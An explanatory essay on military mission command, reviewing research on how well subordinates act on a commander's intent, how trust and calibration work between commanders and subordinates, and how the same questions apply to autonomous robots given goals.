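# Trust and Calibration in Delegating Initiative to Human Subordinates and Autonomous Machines

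## What are delegated initiative, trust and calibration?

In mission command, the superior states the purpose and limits of a task and leaves the method to the subordinate. The superior has to trust that a junior leader who meets a situation the plan did not cover will do roughly what the superior would have wanted. Engineers and psychologists now study a similar trust in autonomous agents, meaning robots or software systems that choose their own actions towards a goal without step-by-step human direction. In both cases someone has to decide how far to depend on a subordinate they cannot see, and whether that subordinate is trustworthy.

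### The bridge and the ford

Suppose a lieutenant leading a platoon of thirty or forty soldiers is ordered to seize a bridge so that her battalion of several hundred can cross a river by dawn. When she reaches the river at two in the morning, the bridge has collapsed and her radio is dead. Her scouts find a ford a kilometre upstream, with a firm bed and water shallow enough for the battalion's trucks.

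The bridge she was ordered to seize no longer exists, but the order's purpose still makes sense. She secures the ford, marks a route to it, and sends two soldiers back on foot to meet the column. She is using the commander's intent, a statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state that is meant to guide action when the plan no longer fits.

The same order might go to a ground robot with cameras, a map and planning software that searches for actions leading to whatever goal its operators have set. If they entered "reach these coordinates and hold them", the robot will stay beside the wreck until its battery runs down. If they entered "find a crossing", it may report the ford as open because the water is shallow enough for a robot, even though a loaded truck would get stuck. Given a looser goal, it may head for an intact bridge five kilometres downstream, in the area of a neighbouring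 battalion whose artillery is about to shell the bridge. The lieutenant would probably avoid that bridge even if nobody had told her to, because much of what a commander wants is implicit intent, the expectations and limits that are not stated in the order.

Armies are already planning to use machines on the ground, though for simpler work than this. According to UA.News' *US Army issues new guide to modern warfare*, a summary of a Defense News report, the Army's new guide provides for autonomous ground, air and coastal vehicles to carry supplies to dispersed forces. The guide also maintains that unmanned systems cannot replace the judgement of service members. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim and needs the same scrutiny as the claim that lieutenants have such judgement.

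### From Prussia to the current manual

After Napoleon destroyed the Prussian army at Jena in 1806, reformers such as Gerhard von Scharnhorst and August von Gneisenau, and later Helmuth von Moltke, came to think that a commander in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did, and would respond better if he had the authority to decide. Moltke, who became chief of the general staff in 1857, wanted superiors to issue only the most essential orders. He argued that a commander who kept intervening took over others' work and piled up more tasks than he could finish. The Prussians tried the method in wars against Denmark, Austria and France between 1864 and 1871, and the German army wrote the principle into its drill regulations in 1888. Soldiers and historians now call it *Auftragstaktik*, literally "mission tactics".

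That is the history given in *Mission Command* (2019), the U.S. Army's doctrinal manual on the subject. It is the Army's own account, and the American part of the history was less straightforward. Patterson's 1995 monograph, *Commander's Intent*, traced that part through the Army's manuals and journals. General William T. Sherman toured Europe in 1871–72 and judged the German system worth considering but not worth copying whole. Eben Swift, who taught at Fort Leavenworth in the 1890s, then adapted German writing on orders and illustrated it with examples from the American Civil War. In 1905 the Army's first formal doctrine included a paragraph for the "Intentions of the Commanding Officer". Swift, however, kept the full explanation for a separate letter of instruction to senior commanders. The field orders that controlled troops in battle held short instructions, which he expected units to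 follow with little change, so a lieutenant who reached a broken bridge would have had little guidance.

Current U.S. Army doctrine reaches further down the chain of command. It calls for soldiers two levels below a commander to remember the intent easily and understand it clearly, and it advises commanders to keep the statement to a brief paragraph and deliver it in person where they can. The same manual implements a NATO standardization agreement on the command and control of allied land forces. No later edition seems to have appeared. The USAREUR-AF Operational Data Team (2026), part of the US Army's command for Europe and Africa, still gave the 2019 date in an unofficial draft list of doctrine in March 2026, and paired the manual with AJP-3, NATO's doctrine for joint operations.

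The 2019 manual has seven principles:

- competence, which soldiers gain through training, education and experience;
- mutual trust between commanders, subordinates and partners;
- shared understanding of the situation and of the operation's purpose;
- commander's intent;
- mission orders, which give the result to achieve and leave out the method;
- disciplined initiative;
- risk acceptance, which the Army separates from gambling, where a commander stakes the force without reasonable information about the outcome.

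The previous edition, the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2012), listed six principles and did not include competence. The addition matters for machines as well as people, because nobody can sensibly leave the choice of method to a subordinate who cannot do the job, however well the two get on. The new edition also clarified the Army's terms. Stenson and Crisco (2019) explained in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* that the Army had been using "mission command" for a philosophy, a staff function and the supporting computer systems. The Army brought back "command and control" as the general term for directing forces and kept "mission command" for its own approach, which is to let subordinates decide as much as the situation allows.

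### Initiative within limits

Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders, when the situation requires it, to serve the commander's intent within its limits.

The U.S. Army would not excuse the lieutenant for staying at the ruined bridge merely because she had been sent there. Subordinates are "required, not just permitted" to use initiative when their orders no longer apply, and a 1941 Army manual threatened harsher censure for inaction than for an error of judgement. A subordinate still follows the plan until she realizes that it no longer suits the situation. If the bridge were standing and the order sound, the lieutenant would be wrong to improvise.

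Her departure from the order is not disobedience, because she is serving the commander's purpose rather than her own wishes. She still owes the commander an account of what she did. The 2012 edition of the U.S. Army's guidance allowed departures only from orders that were unlawful, needlessly risked soldiers' lives or no longer fit the situation, and it told subordinates to report any departure as soon as possible. Sending the two soldiers back down the road is therefore part of the initiative, since without their report the battalion would drive to a bridge that is not there.

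She is also not free to do whatever seems best. If she took a weakly held town beyond the river because she thought it a better prize than any crossing, she would be choosing the end as well as the means, which is autonomy without restriction. *Mission Command* (2020), a paper from the Joint Staff J7, the training staff of the US Joint Chiefs, emphasizes the word "disciplined", meaning that both sides agree the subordinate's actions will stay consistent with the higher intent and the shared context. The bounds of authority make part of that agreement concrete. They are the limits of place, time, targets, resources and permitted actions within which an agent may decide for itself. The bridge in the neighbouring battalion's area is outside her bounds, however well it would serve the purpose.

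Between those limits, the U.S. Army asks subordinates to weigh whether the action will further the higher commander's intent and whether its benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting the coordination of the wider operation. Using the ford clearly furthers the intent. It is less clear that the benefit outweighs the risk, because engineers, artillery and supply trucks have all planned around the bridge, and moving the crossing by a kilometre would disrupt them all. If the radio worked and there were time, she should call first and let the battalion adjust. With no radio and dawn a few hours away, the doctrine favours acting, provided she can stay within the intent.

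The measure of how well she has done is match to intent, the agreement between what a subordinate does in an unforeseen situation and what the commander would have wanted. This differs from success. If a flood upstream closes the ford at four o'clock, the battalion fails to cross, but her choice still matched the intent. If a robot found a usable ford only because of an error in its map, the result would be good but would give no evidence that anyone should send the robot again.

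Under US doctrine, a commander can delegate authority but not responsibility. A lieutenant answers to her commander for how she used her authority, and he answers for what she did. He is also responsible for what a robot does under his command, but although he can inspect, correct or withdraw it, it cannot answer to him.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust is the willingness to depend on another agent when its failure would do harm, so nobody needs to trust a subordinate whose mistakes are harmless. The battalion commander has made several hundred people depend on a lieutenant's judgement by sending one platoon with no backup plan.

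This description is close to the one in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995), which treats trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. The paper also separates trust from trustworthiness, the qualities of an agent that justify depending on it. A commander can trust a lieutenant who isn't trustworthy, or fail to trust one who is. Some commanders are readier than others to trust anyone, which the paper calls the trustor's propensity to trust.

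They based trustworthiness on three qualities. Ability is competence in a specific domain, so a lieutenant who is excellent at night patrols may know nothing about river beds. Benevolence is how much she seems to wish the commander well, beyond what serves her own interest. Integrity is her adherence to principles he finds acceptable, such as reporting the truth about the ford even when it is embarrassing.

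The list needs some adapting for robots, because a robot has no wishes, good or bad. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of research on how people come to rely on automation or fail to, defines trust as an attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Lee and See base trust in automation on performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the machine does and how reliably it has done it. Process is how the machine works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether they intended it for the present use.

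Performance is close to ability. Process roughly corresponds to integrity, since both concern whether an agent acts in an acceptable and predictable way. Purpose corresponds to benevolence, but this match is the loosest because any goodwill belongs to the designers. Suppose a firm builds a robot to haul ammunition along roads, and a battalion sends it to look for fords. Even if its record were flawless and its software sound, the commander would have poor grounds for trusting it, because nobody designed it for that task.

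Trust between soldiers is also mutual. The U.S. Army expects subordinates to use initiative more willingly when they believe that the commander trusts them and will stand by the outcome. The robot does not need this assurance, because fear of a reprimand will not make it hesitate at the river.

Reliance is the observable act of depending on an agent. Lee and See described a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, in which trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour. Factors other than trust also affect reliance. An operator may trust an automatic system but leave it off because there is no time to engage it, or because setting it up takes more effort than it saves. A commander may rely on a platoon he doubts because it is the only one within reach of the river. Counting how often people use a machine therefore measures the effect of such circumstances as well as trust.

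### When trust fits

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the agent is at the task and in the conditions at hand. A commander who learns to trust an unreliable robot less improves his calibration as much as one who learns to trust a reliable robot more. Commanders know the idea from dealing with people. A senior officer quoted by the Joint Staff J7 distinguished earned trust from blind trust, and said that a subordinate who has not yet shown competence and judgement in some area may not have earned full trust there.

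The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* trusted its automated navigation system too much. According to Lee and See, the system malfunctioned, nobody intervened, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills made the opposite mistake, rejecting automated controllers and undermining their potential benefits. The crew's mistake was over-reliance, which means depending on an agent when it is wrong, and the operators' was under-reliance, which means declining to depend on it when it is right. Trust is inferred from behaviour in both cases, but the behaviour could have other causes. An officer might leave a navigation system alone because he is busy, and a mill operator might refuse a controller because he is confident in his own skill.

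Trust needs resolution as well as the right overall level. Resolution is how well a person's trust distinguishes the situations in which an agent is reliable from those in which it is not. If the battalion's robot is nearly always right about roads and often wrong about water, a commander who trusts it moderately on everything may have its average reliability about right, but he will still check its road reports needlessly and send trucks into rivers. Lee and See added that trust can be more or less specific to a machine's separate functions and modes. A commander whose trust is specific in this way would let the robot drive to the ford but send a soldier with a pole to measure the depth.

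## How well do human subordinates act on a commander's intent, and what training helps?

Mission command works only if subordinates act in line with their commander's intent when the plan fails, and few researchers have checked how often they do. *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems* (Shattuck and Woods, 2000) reports one direct test, a simulation with four active-duty US Army battalions.

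### Four battalions and thirty-two decisions

Two of the units were armour battalions, one was mechanized infantry and one was a cavalry squadron, which is equivalent to a battalion. Each unit's commander took part, along with four company commanders, the officers one level down.

The first two weeks looked like ordinary planning. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. He and his staff spent a week turning it into a battalion order that included a statement of intent. The company commanders then had a week to write their own orders and brief them back to him.

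An investigator read both sets of orders and wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, something stopped the company from carrying out its assigned task, but the company could still serve the battalion commander's larger objective. In the second, the company finished its task more easily than expected and had to decide what to do next.

The battalion commander read the reports and said how he expected each company commander to respond. The company commanders then read the same reports and reasoned aloud on video. The battalion commander watched the tapes and judged whether each response matched his own. Former battalion commanders also watched as neutral observers and commented on how each unit handled intent.

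Asking the battalion commander first was a good precaution, because a commander who has already stated his answer will find it harder to persuade himself that he had intended whatever his subordinate did. The battalion commanders also knew that the research was about intent, so they had good reason to write their statements carefully. The company commanders thought they were practising how to write orders.

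Sixteen company commanders each responded to two situations, for a total of 32 episodes. The battalion commanders accepted 17 of the responses as matches, but Shattuck and Woods then rejected six of those, leaving 11. In three of the six, the company commander had stayed where he was, as the battalion commander wanted, but only because he had misread the information he had. In the other three, the two officers' decisions differed substantially, but the battalion commander had accepted the response because the subordinate was "thinking along the right lines".

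| Responses counted as matches | Number of 32 | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that the battalion commander accepted | 17 | 53% | 36–69% |
| Leaving out the three coincidences | 14 | 44% | 28–61% |
| Leaving out the coincidences and the three lenient judgements | 11 | 34% | 20–52% |

The intervals show how far the true rate might plausibly lie from the observed one, but they assume that the 32 episodes were independent. They were not, because each company commander contributed two episodes, and all eight episodes in a battalion shared one battalion order and one commander's standards. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 between responses in the same battalion would leave the 32 episodes with about as much information as 19 independent ones, and would widen the interval in the bottom row to roughly 17 to 57 per cent. The study is therefore good evidence that mismatches were common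 in these battalions, but it can't be relied on for the exact rate in any army.

Whether to use 53 or 34 per cent depends on what the figure is for. If it is meant to show whether subordinates can be depended on, the coincidental matches should not count, since an officer who stays put because he has misread the enemy's position cannot count on the same luck next time. The lenient matches are harder to dismiss, because the battalion commander heard what his subordinate proposed and was content with it.

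Keith Stewart, a Canadian defence scientist, pressed this point in a chapter of Stouffer and Farley's *Command Intent* (2008). As he read the study, the battalion commanders compared each response with the course of action they had chosen, and nobody asked them whether it fell within their intent, which might have allowed several courses of action. A battalion commander who expects the lieutenant at the broken bridge to secure a ford might be just as happy if she found boats, but her response would not match the commander's choice. Stewart suggested that the three lenient matches might be responses that differed from the commander's choice but fell within the intent, and he wondered how many of the 15 rejected responses did the same. If even a few did, the true rate of acceptable decisions was above 53 per cent.

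His objection weakens the 34 per cent figure considerably, but a battalion commander still has to predict what his companies will do in order to position his reserve and artillery. Two companies that each choose a sensible but unexpected course may also get in each other's way. An army needs to know both how often subordinates act acceptably and how often they act as expected, and this study measured something between the two.

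The simulation also had no comparison group. A second battalion commander, given the same brigade order and the same two reports, might have agreed with the first only 60 per cent of the time, which would make the company commanders' 53 per cent a fairly good result. Without a group of company commanders who had seen the order without its intent statement, the simulation could not show whether the statement helped.

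### Where the company commanders went wrong

The tapes give some idea of what separated the officers who matched from those who didn't. The researchers sorted everything the company commanders said into six categories: requests for more information, the state of friendly and enemy forces, procedures, intent, courses of action, and coordination with others. Successful company commanders first worked out where the friendly and enemy forces were. They cited particular procedures and the intent statement in the battalion order, and recognized that they had to coordinate with neighbouring units before moving.

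The unsuccessful ones generally did not refer to the intent statement. Shattuck and Woods described several other faults, without counting them:

- Some officers had faulty tactical knowledge. One decided to reposition his company when there was too little time to do it, so the enemy would have struck its flank on the move.
- A few could not tolerate uncertainty and put off acting until someone gave them more information.
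- Some received reports about enemy units and failed to work them into their picture of the battle.
- Some held to their assigned task after a major event on a neighbouring part of the battlefield had put the battalion's larger purpose at risk.

In some cases the battalion commander and company commander also disagreed about what doctrinal terms meant. If they understand "delay" differently, the company commander can follow the order exactly as he understands it and still not do what the battalion commander intended.

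Only some of these are failures to understand intent. The officer who tried to move his company in too little time may have known exactly what his commander wanted. A clearer statement of intent would not have helped him, but tactical training might have. This supports the U.S. Army's decision to add competence to its principles of mission command.

In studies of nuclear power plants, Woods and his colleagues had found similar errors. Some operators kept following a procedure by rote after circumstances had changed, and others departed from it without knowing enough to do so safely. Training that only encourages initiative would presumably reduce the first kind of error and increase the second.

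### What the order leaves unsaid

Many intent statements are poor guides. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, which ranged from 21 to 484 words. One brigade commander at the Army's National Training Center, who took pride in his statements, wrote a long one that consisted mostly of instructions about which hill to secure and which approach to block. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify the mission, he replied that another task force would not get through unless this battalion did its part. This answer was arguably much better, because it gave the battalion a purpose that would still apply if the plan changed.

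Shattuck and Woods explained the difference by comparing a path with a state. Commanders learned to include purpose, method and end state in their intent, but in this study the method was often very specific, laying out a path of steps from the start of the operation to its end. Such a plan has branches for expected obstacles, but an unexpected event leaves the subordinate with steps that no longer connect. A useful statement would describe the state to reach and the range of acceptable ways to get there.

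Even a well-written statement of intent leaves a great deal out, according to the Canadian defence researchers Pigeau and McCann (2006) in *The Operational Art*. They define intent as an aim together with all its connotations. The explicit part is the stated objective and whatever the commander adds to explain it. The implicit part, which he leaves unsaid to save time, includes the expectations he has set in exercises, the habits of the profession, and the legal and ethical norms of the society the army serves.

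They argue that more writing cannot close the gap because an open-ended military problem has an unlimited number of possible solutions, and far more of them are unacceptable than acceptable. A commander can describe what he wants in a paragraph. If he cannot rely on his subordinates to know what he would never want, he has to list that too, and he will not have time to finish the list. The lieutenant's order at the river, for example, did not forbid driving trucks through a hospital courtyard to reach the ford.

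According to Pigeau and McCann, people share explicit intent mainly through dialogue and implicit intent mainly through socialization, the slow absorption of a group's values by working in it. They came to think that subordinates must also be able to reason through new problems at something like the commander's level, and must want to. Someone who understands the commander perfectly can still follow the letter of an order while ignoring its spirit, as civilian workers do when they "work to rule". Complete agreement would require a unit of the commander's clones, so Pigeau and McCann expect commanders to compensate by spending longer on explanation, picking capable people for key roles and giving harder problems to those who can handle them.

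Much of this theory is stated as hypothesis. It also risks explaining too much, since almost any failure can be blamed on something the commander left unsaid. Shattuck's results do not fit it neatly. The investigator wrote the situations so that, in his judgement, each battalion's written intent statement contained enough to guide a response, and the officers who failed generally did not mention the statement. On that reading, they failed to use intent that had been made explicit.

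The investigator's judgement may have been too generous, however. He had read the battalion orders closely and knew which problem was coming, and a sentence that solves a problem looks much clearer to someone who already knows the solution. Psychologists call a related error the illusion of transparency, the tendency to overestimate how obvious one's thoughts are to others. *Communicating Your Intent* (2024), an article on From the Green Notebook, a website for military leaders, applies it to commanders, who always have their own reasoning in mind and so misjudge how much of it has reached their subordinates.

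To settle the matter, Stewart proposed that researchers compare each battalion's written order with the response its commander said he expected, and work out how much of that response a reader could have derived from the text alone. If most failures occurred where the text gave little help, implicit intent would be the likely cause. If failures were just as common where the text was clear, commanders should first check whether subordinates are reading the orders.

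### Familiarity and confidence

Shattuck found no sign that company commanders matched their battalion commanders better when they had served under them longer, though their time together ranged from one week to 21 months. If implicit intent spreads through shared experience, officers who have served together longer should agree more.

With only sixteen officers, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 or higher to be clearly distinguishable from chance, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from familiarity. Months served together are also a crude measure of shared experience. A captain who has spent eight weeks in the field with his colonel may know him better than one who has spent a year in the same building.

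Commanders seem to believe that subordinates come to understand their intent better over time. Peder Beausang interviewed 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders who had led coalition operations, and asked each to graph the effort they had put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Pigeau and McCann report that most drew considerable effort for the first four to six months and then a marked decline. They attribute the decline to the commanders' growing confidence that subordinates understood their intent correctly.

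The graphs show that the commanders relaxed, but not whether their subordinates had come to understand them better. Given Shattuck's result, a commander's confidence in being understood might grow over time faster than the understanding itself, which might hardly grow at all. That would be the same kind of miscalibration that researchers look for between people and machines. A researcher could test this by repeating Shattuck's procedure with the same officers at intervals over a tour and asking the commander each time how many matches he expected.

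One experiment measured both how accurately subordinates understood the commander's intent and how confident they were. In Multinational Experiment 3, a large exercise with a headquarters spread over several countries, Andrew Leggatt gave more than 100 participants statements about the intent and asked them to mark each one true or false and rate how sure they were. The commander, a major-general in the US Marine Corps, had helped word the statements. Participants in the non-English-speaking countries scored significantly lower than the others but were no less confident, so they did not know that they had missed something. Stewart, who reviewed the experiment in Stouffer and Farley, thought they might have misunderstood the intent, the test statements or both.

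Leggatt also found that staff groups closer to the commander in the organization scored better, entirely because they were better at rejecting false statements about what he wanted. All the groups were about equally good at recognizing the true ones. The closer groups also tended to answer "false" when unsure, but caution alone would have led them to reject more of the true statements as well. Stewart suggested that commanders write down what they want but seldom what they don't want, so rejecting a false statement depends on knowing their implicit intent. This is the closest the evidence comes to directly supporting Pigeau and McCann's distinction, but it rests on a guess, because Stewart did not know whether the false statements described things the commander would have forbidden or merely things he did not care about.

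In Leggatt's experiment, groups closer to the commander understood the intent better, while in Shattuck's, longer service was not associated with better understanding. The two findings are compatible if understanding depends on how much of the commander's reasoning people see. But Leggatt did not assign people to groups at random, and the groups closest to the commander may have had abler officers or work that regularly reminded them of the intent.

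Peter Murphy tried a third kind of test during an Australian Army experiment called Headline 2000. He gave brigade commanders and their subordinate commanders short descriptions of events and asked each of them separately to rank four possible reactions by how well they suited the commander's intent. The sample was too small for statistical analysis. In some cases, the commander and his subordinates ranked the options similarly. In another, three subordinates agreed closely with one another but not with their commander, so they would have worked together smoothly and confidently while acting against his intent.

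All three researchers studied match to intent, but they measured different things. Leggatt's participants recognized statements, Murphy's ranked options that someone else had devised, and Shattuck's had to come up with a response themselves. Shattuck's task is closest to what the lieutenant faces at the river, where she has to think of the ford herself. Geoffrey Hone, Ian Whitworth and Andy Farmilo proposed asking a senior commander only whether a subordinate's orders use the available forces to best serve the commander's intent. That question avoids the problem Stewart found in Shattuck's study because it does not presume a particular solution, but the method was untested when Stewart reviewed it.

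### Rehearsing the unforeseen

Shattuck thought his simulation would make a good training exercise. He observed that US officers practised writing intent statements throughout their schooling but had almost no opportunity to practise interpreting them. Interpretation is hard to teach in schools because it depends on the particular commander and situation. The battalion is a better place to practise it because the people who will have to understand each other already serve together there.

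His exercise follows the study closely. The commander briefs an order, and the subordinate commanders write their own and brief them back. The executive officer, the unit's second-in-command, then prepares three to five situation reports in which the assigned task has become impossible or has succeeded unexpectedly, while the intent still holds. This officer films the commander reasoning aloud about what each subordinate should do, and films each subordinate reasoning about the same reports. Then they all watch the recordings.

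The important part is the discussion afterwards, when the executive officer is meant to find out why the answers differ. One officer may be waiting for certainty that will never come, another may be relying too heavily on the written order, and a third may have learned a different meaning for a doctrinal term. An ordinary briefing is unlikely to reveal these reasons, because a subordinate who repeats the commander's intent word for word shows little more than that he remembers it.

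The exercise needs a video camera, a television and a few hours. All four battalion commanders in the study told Shattuck that it was worthwhile and had shown them how well they were getting their intent across. He predicted that matching would improve dramatically in units with a healthy command climate, but the study did not test this because it measured each battalion only once.

The exercise could also teach subordinates to imitate their commander too closely. Shattuck wanted them to respond as the senior commander would if he could see what they saw. Stewart worried that this aim, while good for coordination, might discourage subordinates from finding their own ways to carry out the intent. A captain who learns from the recordings that his colonel always attacks from the north may start doing the same even where the south is better. A commander can guard against this by asking, for every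 mismatch, whether it surprised him and whether he would have accepted it.

A simpler tool for the same purpose did get a field trial. Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014), in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*, interviewed company leaders at three sites and found that many already ran informal "what if" sessions during quiet moments in the field. The leaders tended to ask one question after another without discussing why an answer did or did not fit their intent. To slow them down, the researchers designed a pocket-sized folding card. It prompts the leader to sketch a scenario, change one thing about it, ask the subordinates what they would do and why, and then explain his own view.

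The scenarios can also involve non-tactical problems. In one sample, a commander's stated intent is to put the mission first and people always, and to help soldiers stay in touch with their families. A soldier home on leave sees a comrade's wife flirting with other men in a bar, and asks his leader whether to tell the comrade. The written intent doesn't cover this, so the leader has to reveal some of his unstated priorities.

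The trial involved 166 soldiers in 49 teams. Some were captains on a career course, whom the researchers randomly assigned to teams, choosing one in each at random to play the company commander. Others came from operational units and worked with their real leaders where possible. After about 25 minutes learning to use the card, the soldiers completed questionnaires, discussed at least two scenarios for 45 to 75 minutes, and completed questionnaires again.

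Average scores rose significantly for shared understanding of the leader's intent, task cohesion (the team's shared commitment to its work) and social cohesion (members' liking for one another). About 70 per cent of participants reported learning something about their leader's intent. Participants were mildly positive about the method, rating its usefulness at 3.73 and their own learning at 3.48 on a five-point scale.

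Orvis and colleagues had no control group, so the gains could have come from almost any friendly conversation of similar length. This is a particular problem for the groups of captains, who were near-strangers and had an hour to get to know one another. The researchers did compare subordinates' answers with the leader's, which is better than asking people whether they understood, but both sides answered on rating scales and either could have moved towards the other. A captain pretending to command a company he has just met also has little settled intent for anyone to discover. The researchers showed the gains in graphs without giving effect sizes. They measured everything on the day and did not test whether the teams later acted any differently in an unforeseen situation.

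The last omission is the most serious, because people can learn to talk well about a problem without getting better at dealing with it. The psychologist Dietrich Dörner taught people concepts for solving complex problems and found that they became more eloquent about their thinking but no better at the task. A chapter on command in *The Operational Art* cites his result as a warning against relying on classroom teaching. A team that has learned to give its leader's answers on a questionnaire may likewise be no better at acting on the leader's intent.

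A better trial could combine Shattuck's exercise with the pocket card, using only equipment that battalions already have. Researchers would assign half the companies in several battalions to scenario discussions and the other half to ordinary tactical training for the same number of hours. A month later, all the companies would face new situations under Shattuck's procedure, with judges who did not know which training each company had received.

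### Debriefs, team training and shared mental models

The evidence is much stronger for the after-action review, in which people discuss, soon after an exercise or operation and in a structured way, what they meant to do, what happened and why. The US military has used it for decades, and hospitals and other organizations run similar debriefs. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined 46 samples totaling 2,136 participants and found that those who had debriefs outperformed the comparison groups by an average of 0.67 standard deviations. That would put a typical debriefed person ahead of about three quarters of the people who had none. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) covered 61 studies and found an average improvement of 0.79 standard deviations across several kinds of training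 outcome.

Those are large effects for so little effort. Reflection may be part of the reason. In an experiment described in *The Operational Art*, people who reflected on their own thinking after each round of a problem-solving task did much better than a control group who spent the time on something unrelated. A review also gives people feedback, which they often don't get on the battlefield. A lieutenant who secures a ford and then hears nothing more about it cannot tell whether her commander thought she had chosen well.

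Neither meta-analysis measured how well subordinates' actions matched their commander's intent. They combined many outcomes from many kinds of work. For example, a surgical team that improves after a debrief has become better at surgery, which it usually performs with its leader in the room. A review should help subordinates read their commander if it covers what he would have wanted. A review that covers only whether the company took the hill on time will probably improve its performance on that kind of task.

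Team training in general has a similar record. Salas, DiazGranados, Klein and colleagues (2008), in *Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?*, combined 45 studies and found a correlation of about 0.39 between training and team performance. Training correlated about as strongly with what team members knew and how they worked together. But "team training" covers many methods, and a battalion commander cannot tell from the average which one to choose or whether it will still work when he is out of contact.

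The usual explanation for such gains is that training builds a shared mental model, meaning that team members understand the task, the situation and one another's likely actions in similar ways. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) combined 65 studies of shared mental models and related forms of team knowledge, and found a correlation of about 0.38 with team performance, which accounts for roughly 14 per cent of the variation between teams. Part of the correlation may arise because success leads team members to see things alike.

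Mission command also requires subordinates to share a mental model with their commander, not only with one another. Murphy's three subordinates shared a mental model that differed from their commander's. Pigeau and McCann also pointed out that much of the early research on shared mental models came from small groups in warship operations rooms and aircraft, whose members had roughly comparable reasoning ability. A battalion, or a coalition force with several languages and levels of training, is much more mixed, and its members could share all the relevant facts and still draw different conclusions from them.

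Personnel turnover limits all these methods. In the monograph *Initiative and Intent*, US Army major Ryan (1997) recalled S. L. A. Marshall's warning that casualties and replacements in a full-scale war leave no time to build automatic responses through drill. Turnover would also leave no time for the understanding that a commander and his captains build over a year of discussions. The evidence for the pocket card is weak, but it may have an advantage here because a new lieutenant and her sergeants could go through a scenario on the day she arrives.

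Ryan argued that initiative requires a subordinate who is willing and able to act, authority that the commander has actually handed down, and information to guide the action. Research on intent has dealt mostly with information and to some extent with ability, but has hardly touched willingness. Shattuck's company commanders had to give some answer on camera, in an exercise where a bad decision would kill nobody and end no careers. Even so, a few chose to wait for more information. The lieutenant at the river may understand her commander perfectly and still stay beside the broken bridge because she doubts that he will back her if the ford turns out to be a mistake.

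## How do trust and team cohesion affect the use of initiative?

Mission command requires trust in both directions. The commander has to trust the lieutenant's judgment, and the lieutenant has to trust the commander to tolerate honest mistakes.

### Why either kind of doubt stops her

A commander who doubts a lieutenant's judgement usually limits what she can decide. He writes a longer order, tells her to call before she changes anything, and sends a staff officer to watch her. Each precaution may be sensible, but together they leave her nothing to decide, so he gets no evidence of whether she decides well. His doubt can then last for years, even if it was wrong from the start.

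A subordinate's doubts about her commander are harder to notice, because from a distance they look like obedience. Suppose she thinks the ford has a 70 per cent chance of holding the trucks. If it holds, she will get praise, but if the trucks sink, she will get a reprimand that hurts five times as much as the praise would please her. If she stays at the bridge, nobody will blame her. She should then act only if the ford has at least a five-in-six chance of holding, so she stays, although the battalion would gladly have accepted a 70 per cent chance of getting across. If the reprimand hurt only as much as the praise pleased her, she would act on anything better than even odds.

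An army can also change her calculation by punishing inaction, as the 1941 manual threatened to do. If she expects a worse punishment for staying than for choosing badly, she is better off acting whatever the odds, even if she is nearly sure the ford crossing will fail. A commander can avoid encouraging this by judging her decision on what she knew at the time and on whether she measured the depth and considered the weight of the trucks. The Prussians made a similar distinction. According to *Understanding mission command* (Sharpe and Creviston, 2015), they preferred mistakes to hesitation, but they expected an officer who could not carry out an order to follow the intention behind it.

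A lieutenant also has to trust the order she is given. Benjamin Daniels, a US Air Force captain, wrote in the U.S. Army's *Special Warfare Journal* in 2025 that subordinates must be able to assume that their superiors have done the analysis and given clear orders with the right intent. Daniels wanted commanders to trust subordinates by default, not as a reward for flawless performance. That would help a lieutenant who never gets a chance to prove herself, but it conflicts with the Joint Staff's distinction between earned and blind trust. One compromise is to start a new lieutenant on decisions where the commander can tolerate mistakes.

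### What soldiers want from a leader

Patrick Sweeney, a US Army colonel, was studying for a doctorate in social psychology when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. General David Petraeus asked him to suspend his studies and help with the operations to take Baghdad. Sweeney quickly designed a study of trust that he could run among soldiers in combat, according to *Patrick Sweeney research featured in 'The 3 C's of Trust'*, from the Wake Forest University School of Business.

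In *The Importance of Moral Courage*, Sweeney reported a ranked list, drawn from his research, of ten attributes of a leader whom soldiers can trust in combat. Competence came first, loyalty second, and honesty and integrity third. A personal connection with subordinates came ninth. The top three correspond closely to the ability, benevolence and integrity that Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed for trust at work in general, and this agreement gives some support to both lists. Tolerance of mistakes is not on Sweeney's list, although soldiers may count it as part of loyalty.

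In *Trust and Influence in Combat*, Sweeney, Thompson and Blanton (2009) then examined how leaders come to have this trust. They tested a model on soldiers in combat and repeated the test outside combat. In both studies, the answers were consistent with leaders earning trust by getting people to depend on one another cooperatively and by being credible, which took good character as well as competence. The researchers used structural equation modelling, which checks whether a proposed chain of causes fits the correlations among people's answers. Other chains might fit the same answers, and the researchers called theirs only a plausible explanation.

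Sweeney's study linked trust to influence rather than initiative. It is good evidence about what makes soldiers willing to depend on a leader under fire, but not about whether they then act more readily when the leader is out of reach. Soldiers who trust their lieutenant may follow her into a river at night, but they may also wait for her instructions whenever the plan fails.

Distance from a leader also affects trust. Sharpe and Creviston, who taught at the Army's staff college, reviewed research in which people trusted their immediate leaders more than leaders higher in the organization. Subordinates far from a leader tend to judge him by his reputation, his past accomplishments and their few dealings with him. The lieutenant may know from daily contact that her captain would forgive a bad ford. But if the battalion commander decides what happens to her afterwards, she has to guess from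 stories about how he treated the last lieutenant who made a mistake.

### Trust and team performance

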